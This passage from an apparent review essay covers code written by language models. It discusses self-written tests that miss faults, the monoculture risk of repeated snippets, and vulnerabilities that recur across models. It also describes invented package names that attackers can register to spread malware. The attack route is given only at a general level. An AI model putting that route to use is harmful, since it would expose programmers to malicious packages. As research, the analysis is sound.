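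Two of the student programs had this problem. The forgotten 180-degree case caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Comparing the two programs' outputs could have exposed the fault through the other 194 failures. But a tester who took agreement as proof of correctness would probably have accepted the 37 shared failures, because a yes-or-no condition has only one wrong answer and both programs gave it.

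### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A generated test usually consists of an input and an expected output. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) distinguishes tests whose input doesn't trigger the fault from tests whose expected output is wrong. A misunderstanding shared by the program and its tests can cause either problem. If a model writes a 3n+1 program on the assumption that the smaller number comes first, its tests may use only ranges in that order and never trigger the fault. The tests may also include a reversed range but list the program's wrong answer as the expected output.

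Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of having a model write its tests before or after the code. They used five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, on Python tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a harder set that requires external libraries. Each model wrote ten programs per task. From the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, the researchers dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, then chose the one that failed the fewest tests for each task.

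When a model wrote tests after producing faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when it wrote the tests first. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues attribute the difference to how models generate text, because the faulty code becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

Even the tests written first missed three quarters of the faults. Some of these misses probably happened because the model misunderstood the task, and others because the researchers deliberately chose faults that few tests expose. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to run a second model's tests on the same faulty programs.

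*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports an even lower success rate when a prompt contains buggy code. Only about 3% of the generated tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the corrected one. Models also wrote many more tests that accepted the faulty behaviour than when the prompt contained the corrected code. The study divides models into "base" and "reasoning" types, but comparing these types does not measure the same model before and after post-training.

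Test generators sometimes discard tests that fail on the current program, assuming the tests are wrong. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out that this can remove the tests that expose a defect.

Repetitive test inputs would also be a problem, though counts of detected faults don't measure repetition directly. If each test has a 10% chance of triggering a fault, ten independent tests find it about 65% of the time, but ten near-copies of one test find it only about 10% of the time, however many lines of code they cover.

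Nogueira and colleagues avoided most of these problems when they built their own test suites. They used GPT-5-mini, which they were not evaluating, to write scripts that generate random, extreme and adversarial inputs from the problem statement. A second agent checked that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules, and human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs. The suites also had to catch small faults they inserted into correct programs, and on average caught 86% of them.

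## Uniform code in use and its security consequences

If a model gives many programmers the same few lines of code, a mistake in those lines reaches every project that keeps them. Security researchers had earlier made a similar argument about operating systems. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that nearly all personal computers ran Windows, so one attack could spread to most of them. Two worms, Nimda and Slammer, had recently attacked millions of Windows computers by copying themselves from machine to machine. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, they pointed out, but not against an attack that works on the spares too. They recommended using more than one operating system. Their argument is named after monoculture, the farming term for planting only one crop.

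The argument extends to generated code if the shared element is a model's coding patterns rather than an operating system. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model that repeats its solutions might also repeat their vulnerabilities. The analogy is imperfect because a flawed web shop, unlike an infected computer, usually doesn't attack others by itself. But an attacker who knows one flaw can still look for it in many programs.

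### One flaw and 1,000 projects

Suppose 1,000 projects each need the same piece of code, such as a login check, and each version has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. The expected number of flawed projects is 50, whether or not the projects share code. If each project uses an independent version, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, and the number of flawed projects will nearly always be between 30 and 70. If all the projects use one snippet, there is a 95% chance that none is flawed and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are.

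Between these extremes, m different snippets might each supply an equal share of the projects. The standard deviation is then 1,000 × √(0.0475/m).

| Snippets in use | Expected flawed projects | Standard deviation | Chance that no project is flawed | Chance that at least half are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 218 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 154 | 90% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 50 | 49 | 36% | below 0.001% |
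| 1,000 | 50 | 7 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Adding a second snippet lowers the standard deviation of the share of flawed projects, but it nearly doubles the chance that at least half are flawed, because a flaw in either snippet is enough. Adding a few more snippets makes that outcome very unlikely.

Sharing code also reduces the work an attack takes. An attacker may have to find 50 different flaws to attack 50 independent projects, but a single flaw found in a shared snippet applies to every copy. Real projects never match the last row of the table, though, because programmers working separately also make the same mistakes.

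The argument applies to generated code only if the code that people use is becoming more alike and the shared parts include the flaws.

### Libraries, languages and naming styles

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench three times. The task descriptions don't name the library in the reference solution. All eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib more than any other libraries.

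Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries, and the reference solutions to the same tasks use 34. The count therefore doesn't show that models have a narrower range than people, although Twist and colleagues call it a lack of diversity because more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. The models' overuse of favourite libraries is better evidence of a narrow range. They used NumPy in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. The instruction to use an external library could have encouraged this, but other wordings of the prompt gave similar preferences.

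Twist and colleagues also asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for five kinds of project. For database projects, every model used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of its answers. For deep learning, three models used TensorFlow every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch. Programmers using different models would therefore have had some variety in their deep learning libraries, but almost none in their database libraries.

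When the prompt left the programming language open, the models used Python for 58% of projects where speed matters, such as a trading platform, and never used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. Twist and colleagues consider this a security risk as well as an efficiency problem. The security risk is debatable, because Python also manages memory automatically and so avoids many errors common in C and C++.

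These results describe what models write, but a programmer can still replace a library before using the code. Evidence from public repositories is closer to code in use, but it mostly concerns names. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) studied GitHub repositories in six languages, including about 225,000 in Python. Tamura and Tsugawa described each repository by 27 features, such as the average length of its function names and the share of names in snake_case (words joined by underscores). They averaged the distance between repositories created in the same quarter.

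For Python, this distance fell 19.7%, from 1.389 in early 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025. The other five languages also had lower distances in their latest quarters, but their earlier trends differed. JavaScript had become more uniform and then more varied again before the recent fall, and TypeScript had been growing more varied for years.

Tamura and Tsugawa looked for a connection with language models by comparing two groups of repositories created in September 2025. In one group, at least one commit message (a programmer's note describing a change) mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek. Python function names in this group averaged 16.0 characters, compared with 13.7 in the other group, and 80% were in snake_case, compared with 73%. In Java, this group used more camelCase, so the difference was towards each language's usual style rather than a single style across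 languages.

Tamura and Tsugawa don't claim that language models caused the convergence. Programmers can use a model without mentioning it, and a message that names one may be about something else. The researchers also downloaded the code after the repositories were created, so older projects had more time to change. A narrower study of GitHub, *code_transformed* (2025), found a decline in single-letter names and names ending in digits, which models tend to avoid. It concludes only that models may be influencing human style.

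The repository studies measure convergence in variable names. Even if models caused it, this convergence has little to do with security, because renaming a variable neither creates nor removes a vulnerability. The claim that the code's logic is also converging is an inference from what models write when researchers test them.

### Vulnerabilities that recur

For *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues had six models write 900 web applications of five types, including shops, blogs and dashboards. They searched the source code for insecure patterns with two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, and linked each finding to a feature such as logging in or uploading a file. They measured how often the same findings recurred in four situations.

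| Model | Same feature | Reworded request | Same type of application | Other types of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 23% | 34% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 35% | 21% | 32% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 25% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 30% | 36% | 53% |
| Composer | 44% | 36% | 46% | 57% |
| Grok | 31% | 12% | 28% | 57% |

Flaws clearly recur, but the scores are far below what they would be if every project used the same snippet and so had the same flaw. Every model scored lowest when the request was reworded. Scores for some features were much higher than average, though. Four of the six models had a recurrence score of 100% for account registration.

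Every model's score was higher across application types than within one type. Kordonsky and colleagues infer that many flaws come from a model's general coding habits rather than from the type of application. That is plausible, but the comparison may be unfair because several other types could supply more programs to match against than one type does.

The models also shared flaws. Kordonsky and colleagues predicted the findings in a model's applications from either its own record or another model's. Under Semgrep, predictions from the model's own record covered 1.36 times as many of the actual findings, so using another model's record kept about three quarters of the coverage. Switching models would change some of the flaws but probably leave many in place.

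The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether web developers would repeat the same flaws when building the same features. Its findings also come from scanners, which raise false alarms. In a manual check, 82% of the CodeQL findings and 74% of the Semgrep findings were real insecure patterns, and not all of those would be exploitable.

Generated programs can share a security flaw even when their code differs. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), which reviews earlier work, models often leave out defensive checks in C programs, such as checks that an index lies within an array, and often default to outdated practices. Greater structural diversity, of the kind that JPlag measures, would not protect programs that all lack the same check.

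Kordonsky and colleagues scanned applications they had generated themselves. Neither they nor the repository studies traced a flawed piece of code from a model into many deployed projects, so this step of the monoculture argument is still inferred.

### Invented package names

Evidence from real software distribution is more direct for package names. A package is a library that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker could publish a malicious package under it, and a programmer who trusted the model might install it. The risk is greater if models keep inventing the same names, because an attacker can then predict them.

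Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Half of the prompts came from questions on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Spracklen and colleagues then checked the packages that the models named against lists of those that existed in January 2024. Of the 2.23 million packages named, 19.7% were invented. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones.

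In a test of repetition, 500 prompts that had produced an invented package were each run ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Some invented names are therefore chance results of sampling, while others are nearly fixed responses. These percentages apply only to prompts that had already produced an invented package, and the test used four models, all from 2024 or earlier.

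Most of the distinct invented names (81%) appeared in only one model's output. But that percentage gives equal weight to a name that appears once and one that appears hundreds of times. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts once each on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common, which made up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the invented mentions.

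Churilov's data show that different models often make the same mistake. He ran each prompt only once per model, so the data can't show whether a model repeats a name when given the same prompt again. The registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of the 104 names.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports the opposite for newer models, finding that most of the names they invented appeared only once. But it used only prompts that had previously led to vulnerable code. Churilov's results are better evidence about shared names because they come from a much broader set of prompts.

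Churilov also found that about 1% of the names (25 of 2,282) gained a real package within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders who wanted to block misuse may have registered some of the others. His list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months. Names on it were no more likely to be registered than the rest, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages the registries had already removed because of malware.

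The rates depend heavily on how researchers count. An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names, but 26 of them turned out to be correct references to real packages whose code uses a different name. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, invented 24.7% of their Python packages. Counting modules that come with Python itself would have raised that figure to 32.3%.

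### When uniform code is safer

The monoculture argument had critics from the start. In *Monoculture*, a printed debate (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith pointed out that an airline standardises its aircraft because each extra type costs money to maintain, even though one type may have a design defect. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report with Geer, later argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), among several objections, that one system secured by experts is much safer than two looked after by less expert staff.

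The same reasoning applies to generated code when the common version is good. The safe way to write a database query keeps the user's input separate from the command. A model that always wrote queries this way would prevent a common type of attack, and variety would only make its code less safe. In the example, if careful review cut the shared snippet's chance of a flaw from 5% to 1%, the expected number of flawed projects would fall from 50 to 10.

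Whether that is worth the risk of a shared failure depends on how damage grows with the number of flawed projects. If each flawed project does the same damage, the shared snippet is better whenever its chance of a flaw is below 5%. But a large outbreak might overwhelm the people who have to fix it, so that damage grows with the square of the number of flawed projects. The expected damage is then 50² + 47.5, or about 2,548 units, for independent code and 1,000,000p for a shared snippet with flaw probability p. The shared snippet is then better only if p is below about 0.25%.

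Schneier also objects that a varied network gives attackers more ways in, and they may need only one. Suppose a company runs 20 of the projects, and a flaw in any of them would expose its data. The chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the code is independent, and 5% if the projects share a snippet. Variety can therefore leave an individual company worse off, even though it protects the whole population from a single disaster.

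In *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, a post to a security mailing list, Cowan (2003) warns against treating security like fault tolerance. Running different versions of a program helps against random, independent faults, but an intelligent attacker can choose where to look.

Identical code doesn't always mean identical risk either. Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, questioned whether computers running different versions and configurations of a system run "essentially the same software". Schneier gives the example of the Storm worm, which infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. Similarly, a flawed function may be harmless in a project that never passes it untrusted input. If only one copy in ten is exposed, a bad shared snippet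 endangers 100 projects instead of 1,000, while independent code would endanger about five.

A repeated flaw is also easier to find and fix, because once someone has identified the pattern, a scanner can search every project for it. Kordonsky and colleagues suggest that model providers write tests for the features where their models repeat mistakes. Each copy still needs its own correction, however. Microsoft can send an update to everyone who runs Windows, but no one keeps a list of the projects that received a particular snippet from a model.

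Libraries are closer to operating systems in this respect. If 1,000 projects all use SQLAlchemy, a flaw in it affects them all, but they can also all install the corrected version. Converging on a well-maintained library is therefore probably safer than converging on a snippet that every project copies. Varied source code may also hide a shared risk, because programs with nothing in common in their own code can still import the same vulnerable library. Something similar may explain why Python programs in Nogueira and colleagues' study were the least alike in their text but had the most correlated failures.

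The research on package names also gives some evidence in favor of uniformity. Spracklen and colleagues found that models that used fewer distinct packages invented fewer packages, and that models invented many more at high temperatures. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, always choosing the most likely token reduced the share of invented packages from 24.7% to 19.3%. Looking up relevant information and adding it to the prompt reduced it further, to 11.5%. But when Spracklen and colleagues made sampling less varied by excluding unlikely tokens, the rate of invented packages rose slightly, which makes sense if some invented names are among a model's most likely answers.

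### Training data or reinforcement learning

None of these studies compares a base model with its own post-trained version, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the repeated libraries, flaws or package names. Twist and colleagues mention post-training and the popularity of libraries in training data as possible causes, but test neither. Sampling settings also contribute. The open models in their study had default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7 and used fewer libraries in the project tasks than the commercial models, whose default was 1.0.

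Churilov suggests two explanations for why all five models invent some of the same package names, both based on what models learn from existing text. Several models may learn a package's informal name from the same tutorials, or they may extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. He also suggests that similar post-training may explain why the five models invent names at such similar rates. He did not test any of these explanations.

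The theory of reinforcement learning predicts different effects on the three kinds of repetition. If several libraries pass the same tests, policy-gradient updates should favour the one that the model already uses most, so the choice of library should narrow. Ordinary tests rarely check security, so a safe and an unsafe program usually earn the same reward, and whichever the model already writes more often should become more common. But a program that imports a nonexistent package normally crashes and earns no reward, so training on test results should reduce invented package names, at least in the kinds of program that the training covers.

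Researchers could check these predictions by giving every Olmo 3 checkpoint the same programming tasks and recording which libraries its code uses, what scanners find in that code, and which packages it invents. They would have to calculate each library's share among working programs only. If the base model already used SQLAlchemy in 99% of its working database programs, post-training could hardly narrow that choice further.
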